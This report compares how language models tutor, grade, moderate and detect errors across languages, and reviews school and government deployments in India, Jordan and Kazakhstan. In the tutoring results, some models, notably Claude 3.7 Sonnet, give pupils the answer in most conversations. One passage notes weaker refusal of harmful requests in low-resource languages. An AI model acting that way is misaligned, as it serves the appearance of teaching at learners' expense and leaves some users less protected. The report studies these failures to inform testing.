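Czech and Telugu have almost the same figures, although they use different scripts and differ in how much web text is available. Neither script nor a shortage of web text can therefore explain why the same thing went wrong in both. Bad translation cannot explain it either, because tutoring is the only task that Gupta and colleagues did not machine-translate.

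They read the Czech conversations and found that the models kept switching distractingly between formal and informal styles. They add that Czech classrooms use a particular kind of language that is probably rare on the web. This may be true, but Ukrainian also has formal and informal forms of address, and the models handled those. It is also hard to see why an inconsistent style would make a tutor reveal the answer.

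I would look first at the model playing the pupil.

The same weak model played the pupil in every conversation. If it understands Czech or Telugu poorly, good hints won't help it, and the tutor may end up supplying the answer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the pupil's language ability limits the results. Gemini is a partial exception. It gave away only 2.5% of answers in Czech and 4.0% in Telugu, but its pupils reached the answer less often than in English (71.5% and 61.0%, against 93.5%). Rerunning the conversations with a pupil model known to be good at Czech would show how much of the collapse is due to the tutors.

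According to the abstract of the published version, at least some models more or less maintain their performance in all the languages. The preprint's results support this for GPT-4o on misconceptions, where it lost at most 3.1 points, but not on tutoring, where its score fell from 94.7% in English to 50.1% in Telugu and 43.8% in Czech. No other model with a good English tutoring score maintained that score in those two languages.

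### Habits that have nothing to do with language

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tutoring score in English was only 22.1%. Its pupils reached the right answer in 96.5% of conversations, more often than GPT-4o's pupils, but in 84.0% Claude had told them the answer. In the other languages, it gave away the answer in 69% to 81% of conversations. Its scores in Persian and Telugu are higher than in English because it gave away slightly fewer answers, so the higher score in Telugu doesn't mean that it teaches better in that language.

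Behavior like this distorts comparisons between languages, because a model that fails in every language shows no gap between them. The average tutoring gap between English and Telugu is 44 points with Claude included and 54 without it.

The feedback task has a similar problem. Even in English, the best model chose the right comment only 53.4% of the time, and Claude scored 17.0%, which is worse than guessing. The models tended to pick the comment that explained the correct answer, reasoning that it would be the most informative whatever mistake the pupil had made. Some teachers might choose the same comment, so the low scores reflect both a lack of skill and a disagreement about what good feedback is. Better instructions might raise scores in every language.

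### Do the scores follow the amount of text?

Gupta and colleagues write that performance "somewhat corresponds" to how much of each language is in the training data. A rank correlation is a simple way to check this. It compares the order of the languages by score with their order by amount of text:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of languages and *d* is the difference between a language's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

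Ranked by reported average, the six languages other than English are Ukrainian, Arabic, Persian, Hindi, Czech and Telugu. Ranking them by number of Wikipedia articles swaps only Hindi and Czech, so the rank correlation between the average and the article count is 0.94 (1 − 12/210, where the squared rank differences, Σ*d*², sum to 2). With the paper's Common Crawl shares in place of article counts, Σ*d*² is 8 and the correlation is 0.77.

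But the second figure relies on the paper's faulty Czech share of 0.10%. Any share above Persian's 0.74% moves Czech from fifth to first in share, while it stays fifth in score. This raises Σ*d*² to 28 and lowers the correlation to 0.20. Leaving out Telugu as well lowers it to −0.40.

The choice of average matters just as much:

| Average used | Wikipedia articles | Common Crawl, as printed | Common Crawl, Czech corrected |
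|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Recalculated from the detailed results | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| English instructions, with translation grading instead of tutoring | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

In the last row, Czech has the highest average of the six languages, which fits its true share of the web. The misprinted share made it look as if a shortage of Czech text had caused the collapse in Czech tutoring performance. With the correct figure, the amount of text predicts the order of the languages fairly well on the other three tasks, but not on tutoring.

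Six languages are too few to prove much either way. Of the 720 possible orders of six languages, 37 would give a correlation of 0.77 or more, so chance alone would produce one that high about 5% of the time. The two Brahmic-script languages also have the least text in the crawl, so the effect of script would look much like the effect of having little text. Separating the two effects would require a Brahmic-script language with plenty of text, which may not exist, or several Latin-script languages with as little text as Telugu, which are easy to find.

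### Instructions in English or in the pupil's language

A developer building a Hindi tutor has to decide whether to write the model's instructions in Hindi or English. Gupta and colleagues compared English instructions with translated ones on every task except tutoring. Scores averaged 71.6% with English instructions and 66.2% with translated ones. In the eight-language version, the scores were 72.7% and 67.2%, according to the research notes *English prompts outperform translated prompts across all languages tested* (2026).

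The advantage looks much less general when the results are split by model. The table shows the average number of points each model gained or lost across the six languages when the instructions were translated.

| Model | Misconceptions | Feedback | Grading translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | −12.4 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.0 | −12.8 | +5.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −18.1 | −0.6 | −27.8 |
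| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.8 | +0.8 | +6.8 |
| Mistral Large | −22.6 | −12.6 | +4.8 |
| Command A | −1.5 | −4.9 | −1.2 |

Claude and Mistral account for almost all of the loss on misconceptions. Four of the six models did better at grading translations when the instructions were translated, and Gemini's score in Telugu rose from 51.9% to 82.1%. But GPT-4o's Telugu feedback score fell from 45.2% to 13.9% with translated instructions.

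Some of these drops are too large to be explained by poor understanding. Claude told good Hindi translations from spoiled ones 92.1% of the time with English instructions, but only 56.5% of the time with Hindi instructions. The sentences were the same in both cases, so Claude could evidently read them. Perhaps the translated instructions led it to answer in a form the scoring program didn't expect, as seems to have happened in some exam benchmarks.

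The instructions were also machine translations. People who knew the languages checked them, but Gupta and colleagues concede that instructions written directly in each language might have worked better. They still recommend English instructions, partly because the model then reasons in English and English-speaking developers can check its reasoning. English is a reasonable default, but developers who can test both English and the target language should do so, since the better choice changed with the model and the task.

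### Simulated pupils

Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating LLM-to-LLM Tutoring for Multilingual Math Feedback*, studied the language in which hints are given. They used the 250 problems of MGSM, a translated school mathematics test, in 11 languages. A student model tried each problem. If its answer was wrong, a tutor model wrote a hint based on the attempt and the correct answer, and the student model tried again. The student models were Mistral 7B, which works mainly in English, and the multilingual Aya 8B. The tutors were two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The study tested 352 combinations of models, instruction languages and hint languages.

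They measured the pupil's relative gain:

gain = (accuracy after the hint − accuracy before) / accuracy before × 100

The following average gains are for the larger tutor, with the pupil's instructions in the language of the problem.

| Languages and pupil | English hint | English hint, machine-translated | Hint in the pupil's language, tutor instructed in English | Hint in the pupil's language, tutor instructed in that language |
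|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource, Mistral 7B | 11.3% | 10.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| High-resource, Aya 8B | 4.0% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Low-resource, Mistral 7B | 12.1% | 6.6% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Low-resource, Aya 8B | 27.6% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 20.5% |

The low-resource group consists of Bengali, Telugu, Thai and Swahili. Three of these use Brahmic scripts, so the comparison can't separate script from resource level. Gains are measured relative to the starting score, so the larger gains in this group don't show that hints worked better there. A pupil that improves from 10% to 15% gains 50%, while one that improves from 60% to 65% gains 8%, although both solved the same number of extra problems.

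In their abstract, Tonga and colleagues stress the benefit of hints in the pupil's own language, especially in low-resource languages. Their results support this only for Mistral 7B in the low-resource languages. In the other three rows of the table, English hints did best, though the difference is tiny in the high-resource languages.

The second column is the most revealing because it tests the same hints as the first, translated into the pupil's language by Google Translate. In the low-resource languages, translation reduced the gains of the small models acting as pupils by about 40%. Either the translations were bad or the models read English better than Telugu. A child in a Telugu-speaking village reads Telugu better than English, so the advantage of English hints almost certainly doesn't carry over to real pupils. Tonga and colleagues cite research finding that pupils developed stronger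 numeracy when they got mathematics feedback in their native language than when they were taught in a second language.

The last two columns are more useful to a developer because in both, the pupil gets hints in its own language. In the low-resource languages, these hints helped more when the tutor's instructions were also in the pupil's language (an average gain of 17.7%, against 11.5% with English instructions). This runs against the advice to keep instructions in English. However, the score doesn't penalise hints that give away the answer, so some of the difference could come from such hints.

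### Correct facts and fair marks

In both tutoring experiments, the tutor model was given the right answer, but a pupil who asks a chatbot about photosynthesis or the French Revolution depends on the model's own knowledge. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (Berman, Kansal and Liu, 2025) tested the Llama 3.1 models on factual questions suited to middle and high school pupils. It found that the models added irrelevant material and gave less truthful answers outside English, and that they did worse in rarer languages. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the best models now recall facts at this level well in most large languages, so the result applies mainly to schools that run small or old models to save money.

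Grading written answers is harder to test than spotting a swapped word, because someone has to decide the right mark. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compares native speakers' and GPT-5.2's ratings of 100 language-tutoring responses in ten African languages. The native speakers usually gave higher marks, particularly for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy. They and the model agreed more on fluency. They disagreed more on Yoruba and Zulu than on Amharic, Somali or Oromo, so Latin script was no advantage here. The native speakers may have been generous, or the model may have undervalued good Yoruba.

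*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a slight tendency in the other direction, with models grading English, Spanish and Basque text too high more often than too low. It also finds that keeping the marking criteria in English often works better than translating them. Spanish and Basque both use Latin script, so it is unclear whether the same holds for Hindi or Arabic. Because one study found marks too low and the other too high, a school can't correct a model's grading by adding or subtracting the same amount in every language.

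## Tone, moderation and error checking across languages

A model can be equally accurate in two languages and still teach pupils differently. For instance, it might tell a pupil using one language that an essay is weak but praise the effort of a pupil using the other. Accuracy scores don't measure this difference, or how well the tools that check a model's answers or filter abusive posts work in each language.

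### Warmth in Hindi, rigor in Russian

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) compares Claude's replies in the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai. It covers 309,815 anonymized conversations, about 5,000 for each combination of language and model. All involved subjective tasks, such as advice on whether to take a new job.

The researchers started with 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's replies, such as encouragement or accuracy, and merged similar ones into 339. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers used a statistical method to derive four axes from the values that tended to occur together. Each axis has contrasting groups of values at its ends. The analysis controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so different requests should not explain the differences between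 languages.

| Axis | Languages towards the first end | Languages towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor or execution (a polished, confident answer) | Dutch | Indonesian |

Script doesn't explain this pattern. English and Russian are both at the rigorous end despite using different scripts, while Dutch and Indonesian share Latin script but are at opposite ends of the last axis. The amount of text fits the first axis better, since English and Russian have far more web pages than Arabic and Hindi. Anthropic suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data. Some languages' data may also contain more professional writing. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language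 Models*, mentions that replies may also be uneven because the people whose ratings shape a model mostly speak English.

Anthropic charts the languages' positions, but its text gives figures only for the differences between models. The largest difference is on the deference–caution axis, where Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.38 standard deviations apart. If conversations follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. A gap of that size between languages would be hard to notice in one conversation but could add up over a school year.

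The four axes capture only 15% of the variation between conversations. The labels may also be biased towards some languages. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned them, so it was partly judging its own replies. If it treats ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, Hindi replies will score as warmer even when the advice is the same. Anthropic tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't rule out remaining bias.

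### Gentler corrections or fewer of them

Anthropic says it isn't sure how much of this variation is desirable. In *One Model, Many Personalities*, the product manager hilaryan (2026) argues that imposing English-style rigor on every language would itself be a bias. But she adds that some of the differences almost certainly come from whatever text was available for training, which may not reflect how people speak. She wants people who live in the affected countries to decide which differences to keep.

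A missing correction is a much bigger problem for a pupil than a softer tone. A Hindi tutor that praises the effort before pointing out a mistake may be following local manners, but one that never mentions the mistake has failed. Anthropic's description of rigor includes correcting details and challenging assumptions, so pupils writing in Hindi may get fewer corrections as well as gentler ones.

The study can't settle this, because the conversations differed between languages and involved tasks with no single right answer. A better test would put the same ten mistakes into a Hindi essay and a Russian one, count how many the model points out, and have native speakers rate the tone separately. If the model found nine in Russian and six in Hindi, it would be checking the Hindi essay less well, however polite its tone.

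### Detecting invented answers

A hallucination is a false answer that a model presents as fact. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested programs that try to flag such answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one example, Llama 70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County when asked in English or German, but named other places when asked in Hindi or Bengali.

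The most successful error detectors are small classifiers that use the model's internal activity as it begins to answer. Researchers train them on activity from answers already marked right or wrong. Other detectors compare several of the model's answers to the same question and treat disagreement as a warning sign.

The table gives averages for one of the internal detectors, calculated from the percentage changes that Datta and colleagues report. A detector's score is the percent chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 50.

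| Language | Capitals: model accuracy | Capitals: detector score | Humanities exam: model accuracy | Humanities exam: detector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 79 | 66% | 79 |
| German | 64% | 75 | 56% | 75 |
| Hindi | 32% | 71 | 46% | 66 |
| Bengali | 28% | 74 | 42% | 62 |
| Urdu | 26% | 70 | – | – |

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors often lose several times less accuracy than the models they check. That comparison flatters the detectors, because a useless detector still scores 50, while a model that knows no capitals scores close to zero. A fairer measure is the share of the advantage over guessing that disappears:

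share lost = (English score − other score) / (English score − guessing score)

The detectors keep much more of their advantage than the models on simple facts, but hardly more on exam questions. On capitals in Bengali, the models lose 64% of their advantage and the detector loses only 17%. On the humanities exam, where the models would score 25% by guessing, both lose 59% in Bengali. In Hindi, the models lose 49% on the exam and the detector loses 45%.

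Even a detector that works equally well in English and Bengali gives less protection in Bengali, because more of the Bengali answers are wrong. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Out of 100 English answers about capitals, it lets through about 54 right ones and 7 wrong ones. Out of 100 Bengali answers, it lets through about 20 right ones and 22 wrong ones, so more than half of the answers that pass are wrong.

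These results also depend on training the detector in the language it will check. When Datta and colleagues trained a similar detector only on English answers, its score on capitals fell to about 62 in German, 56 in Bengali, 54 in Hindi and 52 in Urdu, barely better than guessing. Training on all five languages brought the scores back to between 67 and 72. A developer who has tested a detector only in English therefore has little reason to trust it in Urdu. These detectors also need access to the model's internals, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give customers.

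### Models as judges

Developers also use models as judges, for instance to choose the better of two answers when training or testing another model. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 22 models on this in 25 languages. The judge saw an image, a question and two answers, and had to pick the better answer. Gemini 3 Pro translated the text from English, and every judge saw each pair in both orders. These averages by script are calculated from the results for each language:

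| Languages | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-32B | InternVL-3.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.7% | 69.6% | 62.0% |
| 12 other Latin-script languages | 81.5% | 69.6% | 59.2% |
| Russian and Ukrainian (Cyrillic) | 81.0% | 70.0% | 59.5% |
| Kazakh (Cyrillic) | 80.6% | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| Arabic and Persian (Arabic script) | 81.4% | 68.1% | 59.0% |
| Hindi and Bengali (Brahmic) | 80.8% | 67.3% | 57.8% |

GPT-5 never scores more than 1.1 points below its English result. The two open models are a little weaker in Hindi and Bengali, but their largest drop is from the two Slavic languages to Kazakh, all of which are written in Cyrillic. There is much less text in Kazakh than in Russian. Turkish, which is related to Kazakh but written in Latin script, is also among the weakest languages for both open models, so Cyrillic is unlikely to be the cause.

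Guessing between two answers scores 50%, so small drops matter here too. Qwen3-VL-32B's 7.6-point drop in Kazakh removes 39% of its advantage over guessing. The study didn't measure how well models answer the same questions in each language, so it doesn't show whether judges lose more than the models they judge. The list also lacks Telugu, in which models grading pupils' translations did only modestly better than random marking.

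Translation quality had a larger effect than script. When a cheaper Gemini model translated the material, Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 58.1%. Task type mattered even more. GPT-5 chose correctly in 87.7% of mathematics cases but only 60.9% of general ones.

A judge can also favour an answer because of its position. For the InternVL models, reversing the order of the answers changed accuracy by 16 points in English and by an average of 31 in other languages. For Gemma 3, the corresponding changes were 5 and 10 points. Running every comparison in both orders is therefore advisable when using a small model as a judge outside English.

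### Matching posts to fact-checks

Fact-checkers can save time if someone in another country has already checked the same claim. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven open models from 2024 could identify such claims in 20 languages. For each social media post, a search program found similar fact-checked claims, and the model had to decide which were relevant.

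The models generally did worse in Slavic languages, Hungarian and Burmese. But differences between languages persisted after Google Translate translated all the material into English, so the posts in some languages were probably harder. Scores were about 4.5 points lower on average when the post and the claim were in different languages.

Translating everything into English helped some models far more than others. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 60.6 to 77.0 out of 100, while Mistral Large's fell from 82.5 to 81.6. Translation mainly helps models that handle the original language poorly. It doesn't fix the most common error among those Vykopal and colleagues reviewed, which was treating two claims as related just because they shared a topic, such as vaccination.

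### Hate speech in Urdu

Models have refused harmful requests less reliably in some low-resource languages, and Anthropic says its evaluations find differences between languages in how Claude handles sensitive requests. Moderation, in which a model screens what other people write, can also vary in quality between languages.

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) tested five models on about 4,400 social media posts. Some were in Nastaliq, the style of Arabic script normally used for Urdu, and others were in Latin letters or mixed Urdu with English. Each model labelled a post as hateful, offensive or normal, translated it into English, and then labelled its own translation.

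| Model | Label changed | Normal in the original, harmful in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

Most of the changes were either switches between "hateful" and "offensive" or cases in which the model was stricter with the original, not missed harm. But the last column gives shares of all posts, including harmless ones. If half the posts were harmful, Gemini's 4.3% would mean it missed about 9% of the harmful ones.

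Translating a post changes its language and wording as well as its script, but Kara-Isitt and colleagues attribute the changed labels purely to script. One of their checks suggests that wording matters a great deal. They had two other programs translate 125 of the posts into English, and the three larger models gave the two English versions different labels in 14% to 23% of cases. The labels differed less often between the original and the Google translation, in 12% to 15% of cases. One of the two programs was probably poor at Urdu, which would inflate the first range. Still, many of these posts seem to be borderline cases that can change label after any rewording.

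Labels changed least for posts in Latin letters, with or without English mixed in. In translation tests, romanized Urdu did far worse than Urdu in its own script. However, a program had romanized those sentences, while people wrote these posts in Latin letters themselves. The posts also came from different collections, one of them built to study emotions, so the Latin-letter posts may have been easier to classify. Converting the same posts from one script to the other would be a fairer test.

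A consistent label can also be wrong. Of the posts that human annotators had marked as hateful, all five models called 1,216 normal in the original. Nobody has reviewed these cases, and some of the annotators' labels may be wrong, since one post marked as hateful in a pilot defended a religious minority. *An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* (2026) also reports that inconsistent labels in existing datasets limit how well detectors perform.

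There is little other research to compare these results with. Kara-Isitt and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from nine editions of a leading workshop on online abuse and found five or six papers on German and none on Urdu or Bengali.

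## Deploying a model in schools and public services

Schools and government offices already use language models in Arabic, Hindi, Kannada, Marathi and Kazakh. For these programmes, they mostly publish numbers of users and hours saved. Two of the programmes below report better test results, but in one of them, Darsel, pupils do not chat with a language model.

| Programme | Place and language | Language model | Published result |
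|---|---|---|---|
| Darsel | Jordan, Arabic | Only helps staff write and check material | Mathematics scores up 0.25 standard deviations in a pilot |
| PadhaiWithAI | Tonk district, India, Hindi | Not stated | Pass rate up 3 points, against 1 point across the state |
| Shiksha Copilot | Karnataka, India, Kannada | GPT-4o, with Sarvam-1 as translator | Less planning time, but heavy editing of the Kannada |
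| TALI | Maharashtra, India, Marathi | A Gemini-based model | 95% accuracy relative to teachers' marks |
| eGov GPT | Kazakhstan, Kazakh and Russian | Several, including AlemLLM | 84% accuracy in Kazakh for an earlier assistant |

Kannada is related to Telugu and has its own Brahmic script. Marathi uses Devanagari, like Hindi.

### Do pupils learn more?

Darsel, a non-profit organisation, lets pupils practise mathematics over WhatsApp. Its software picks questions, hints and explanations from a collection of more than 500,000. According to *Impact Evaluation of the Darsel Math Personalized Learning Platform in Jordan* (Bold and colleagues, 2026), language models only help to write and check this content, and a mathematics expert approves all of it, including the Arabic explanations, before pupils see it.

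WISE's page *Darsel* describes a two-month pilot with 320 pupils in ten Jordanian schools. WISE, a Qatari education initiative, helped pay for the work. Mathematics scores rose by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. But these pupils solved about 1,900 problems each, and such heavy use is unlikely in a national programme. In 2024–25, when Darsel was available to seventh-graders across Jordan, 43% of them registered properly and used it at least once, and perhaps another 22% used it without registering. The IndiaAI Mission's *Casebook on Real-World Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026) attributes the same 0.25 gain to randomised evaluations, but WISE mentions neither random assignment nor a comparison group.

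Bold and colleagues are now running a much stronger test. They randomly divided 294 schools into three equal groups: one without Darsel, one with the usual Darsel, and one with Darsel and extra support for teachers. With about 21,000 sixth-graders, the trial has a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. It ends in August 2027. It won't measure how well a model tutors in Arabic when it writes its own explanations.

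The best evidence for that kind of tutoring comes from Sierra Leone, where schools teach in English. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports on a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools. After eight weeks of lessons with Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which asks questions instead of giving solutions, pupils scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in mathematics than the comparison group. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Google DeepMind was testing its own company's product, but it registered the trial in advance.

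Two Indian trials could show whether this works elsewhere. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman) describes a planned trial in physics and chemistry lessons in 240 classrooms in Lucknow, with about 9,000 pupils, but doesn't name the language of the lessons. In the second trial, *Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning* (Bhardwaj and Bhutoria, 2026), teachers in Rajasthan used a customised GPT on classroom smartboards to revise mathematics and science. Bhardwaj and Bhutoria registered the trial only after collecting the data, and the entry gives neither results nor the language. Seven of the 22 schools assigned to use the model dropped out because their teachers had to update the electoral roll. None of the comparison schools dropped out, so the comparison is weaker even if the schools that left were typical.

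No published trial seems to show whether pupils learn more from a model that tutors them live in a Brahmic-, Arabic- or Cyrillic-script language. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of AI tutoring research, treats it as an open question whether one tutoring method works across languages.

PadhaiWithAI, used in Tonk, a district of Rajasthan, solves textbook problems in Hindi or English and generates practice questions. *Tonk’s AI Leap* (2025), published by the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog, reports that after six weeks the district's pass rate in the Class 10 mathematics exam was 96.4%, up three percentage points on the previous year, while the rate for the whole state rose by one. The smaller rise across the state makes an easier exam an unlikely explanation for the extra two points. But the district also introduced two mathematics periods a day, weekly tests and alerts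 about absent pupils, which could have produced those two points without any AI.

### Marking in Marathi and Hindi

TALI marks handwritten exams in Marathi and English. *Bridging Digital and Linguistic Divides* describes a pilot with 225 pupils in 12 rural schools, in which TALI marked a 50-mark exam in under 32 seconds and cut teachers' marking work by up to 40%. Its accuracy relative to the teachers was 95%. The paper also reports that 12% of scores differed between the teachers' marking and the model's, and interprets this as a sign that the model was more precise, but the difference alone can't show who was right. If a second teacher marked the same exams, the model's differences from the teachers could be compared with the teachers' differences from each other.

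Even a small error rate produces many mistakes when such a system is widely used. NDTV reported that teachers in Jodhpur, another district of Rajasthan, used an AI app to evaluate more than 300,000 test papers from 70,000 pupils in Hindi- and English-medium schools. If 5% of those evaluations were wrong, more than 15,000 papers would be affected, and teachers who adopted the app to avoid marking would not be looking for the mistakes.

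### A government assistant in two Cyrillic-script languages

Kazakh and Russian are both written in Cyrillic, but far more text is available in Russian. If Kazakhstan's eGov GPT assistant works worse in Kazakh than in Russian, the script is unlikely to be the reason.

The assistant helps people with about 50 government services, and the government wants it to cover 150 by the end of 2026. Users can type or speak in either language. It can use several models, including AlemLLM, which officials describe as the main national model. The government has told central agencies to stop building their own AI agents for citizens unless the agents connect to eGov GPT. A weakness in the assistant's Kazakh would therefore affect many services at once.

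In the opinion piece *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian*, Ahn (2026) points out that the available test results don't establish how well eGov GPT serves Kazakh and Russian speakers. Staff tested an earlier assistant, eGov AI, and reported 84% accuracy on 2,475 Kazakh questions and 86% for a "general version", but didn't give the language or number of questions for the latter. They checked only answers, whereas eGov GPT also prepares applications, and an assistant can fill in the wrong form even if it correctly explains how to replace an identity card.

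Kazakhstan's schools are at an earlier stage. In May 2026, the president ordered them to introduce AI. By late August he was complaining of delays, according to The Times of Central Asia's *AI in Education*, and a pilot began in ten small rural schools on 1 September. Some schools had started before the pilot. In June, Kazinform's *Казахстанские школы тестируют ИИ на практике* (2026) reported 33 institutions and about 20,000 users on WONK, a Kazakh platform that includes an AI tutor.

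### Using a global model directly

The simplest way to serve speakers of a language is to send their messages untranslated to a model such as Gemini or GPT and have it answer in the same language. The developer only has to write the instructions, pay for the tokens and, usually, add relevant documents.

*ASHABot (2024)* describes a chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan, who have three to four weeks of initial training. The workers ask questions over WhatsApp, and GPT-4 answers using government guidelines and the workers' handbooks. Twenty health workers and 15 nurse-midwives took part in the field study, which showed how they used the bot but was far too small to measure any effect on patients' health.

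The handbooks matter more in Hindi than they would in English, because models often can't recall a little-known fact they learned in another language but can use it when it is in the prompt. An office can therefore put a local rule in the prompt instead of relying on the model to remember one it saw only a few times in training.

The strongest models now do almost as well on translated exams in Hindi or Arabic as in English. Smaller models' scores drop more, and some tokenizers make messages in these languages more expensive. Exam scores don't measure other failures, such as a tutor that gives away the solution in only some languages.

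### Translating into English and back

In a translation pipeline, one program turns the user's question into English, a model answers in English, and another program translates the answer back. This lets a model with poor Telugu use its better English. But each translation can spoil the result. Suppose the first preserves what matters in a share *t*₁ of questions and the second in a share *t*₂ of answers. If the errors are independent, then

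pipeline accuracy ≈ *t*₁ × *E* × *t*₂

where *E* is the model's accuracy in English. Asking directly gives an accuracy of *L*, so the pipeline wins only if

*t*₁ × *t*₂ > *L* / *E*

The right-hand side is the relative score. It is 99.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 in Hindi, so each translation would have to be right 99.7% of the time to break even. It is 87.0% for Claude Haiku 5.5 in Yoruba, so about 93.3% would be enough. These figures come from exam questions and won't apply to every task, but they explain why translation helps weak models and can harm strong ones, as it did in the fact-checking study by Vykopal and colleagues.

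The extra programs also cost money and make the user wait. A translator has to handle what people type, including romanized Hindi and sentences that switch into English halfway.

Shiksha Copilot, which writes lesson plans for public schools in Karnataka, avoids some of these problems by translating in advance. GPT-4o drafts each plan in English from the state's textbooks, and experienced teachers correct it. Sarvam-1, a language model made for Indian languages, then translates the plan into Kannada, and Kannada-speaking teachers correct the translation. The developers had trained Sarvam-1 further on textbook sentences and sample lesson plans.

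*Shiksha Copilot* (Varuvel Dennison et al., 2025) compared the plans before and after teachers corrected them. Teachers edited 4.1% of the sections in the English plans and 94.4% in the Kannada ones. Most of the English edits changed only details such as line breaks and punctuation. Excluding edits of this kind, teachers changed the content of about 1.2% of the English sections and 92% of the Kannada ones.

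Many of the corrections were to words a pupil would need. The translation used *kannadigalu* ("glasses") in a lesson about mirrors, and a word for "uniformity" instead of the textbook term for symmetry. Long sentences were grammatically confused, and some phrases were half English, such as *oxygen cakra* for the oxygen cycle. Mathematics was the worst subject, with edits to 99.0% of sections, perhaps because its Kannada terms rarely occur in everyday language.

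The Kannada figures come from only 26 plans, against 965 in English, and different teachers edited the two sets. Some teachers are stricter than others, but the share of sections edited by those who corrected the English plans ranged only from none to 16.7%, which is too small a difference to explain a gap of 90 points. We can't tell from an edit whether the original was wrong or merely clumsy. The study shows that this translation needed a lot of work, but it didn't test plans that GPT-4o wrote directly in Kannada, so we can't conclude that translation is the worse method.

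The programme still seems to have been worthwhile. It reached 1,043 teachers, who used to spend 45 to 90 minutes on the lesson plan their superiors demand for the records. With the programme, most needed less than 15 minutes. The study looked at teachers' time, stress and trust in AI, so it is unknown whether their pupils learned more.

Correcting a translation by hand is practical when a thousand teachers will use the same plan, but not in a live chat. A school's Kannada chatbot would therefore show pupils the kind of text the teachers had to correct, unless the school found a better translator or a model that writes good Kannada itself.

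### Using a regional model

Several countries and companies are building models for their own languages. Examples include models from Sarvam and BharatGen in India, AlemLLM in Kazakhstan, Falcon Arabic in Abu Dhabi, and ALLaM in Saudi Arabia. Their developers usually add local text to the training data, and some adapt the tokenizer so that local words take fewer tokens. A government can run such a model on its own computers, which may matter more to a health ministry than a few points of accuracy.

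However, a national developer rarely has the money to train a model as large as the best global ones, and a smaller model generally knows less and reasons less well in any language. The Shiksha Copilot result is a reason for caution, because its translator was built on an Indian model, Sarvam-1, and trained further on Kannada textbooks. But Sarvam-1 dates from 2024, and translating long lesson plans is only one task, so it would be unfair to judge the regional models of late 2026 by this result.

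A regional model may not keep its main advantage, which is its local text. Omirgazy (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's Kazakh Language Push Shows Why AI Must Go Beyond English* that Qazaq Tili, an association that promotes the Kazakh language, has collected 14 billion tokens of Kazakh text. It initially gathered more than 10 billion of them from archives, museums, libraries and other sources. Qazaq Tili works with OpenAI to improve ChatGPT's Kazakh. If global developers can get the same archives, a national model is worth its cost only if it has other benefits, such as control over citizens' data or independence from a foreign supplier.

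A product's local name is also little guide to which model it uses. The IndiaAI Mission's casebook describes BharatGen's Yojaka as an assistant for creating lessons in several Indian languages, built with Google's AI tools. The trial it describes in most detail involved marking spoken English. The trial cut marking time by about 30%, but it provides no evidence of how well a BharatGen model handles Hindi.

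Services can mix the three methods, as eGov GPT does by using several models. This may well give the best answers for the money, but it makes testing harder. If the system sends Kazakh questions to one model and Russian questions to another, any difference in the results could come from the models as well as the languages.

### Testing before use

Someone choosing between these methods can learn more from a few hundred well-chosen questions than from any published ranking. The questions should come from the people who will use the service, and speakers of the language should write them down in the words those people would use. Translated questions tend to be tidier than real ones, and they include any mistakes the translator made.

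Qazaq Tili and OpenAI have built a set of Kazakh tests that covers grammar, natural phrasing, proverbs, translation, children's literature and safety. A separate set of 500 questions covers Kazakh history and culture. A publisher of children's books could use the tests to pick a model, but they don't measure whether a model can guide someone through replacing an identity card, which is what a government office might need to know.

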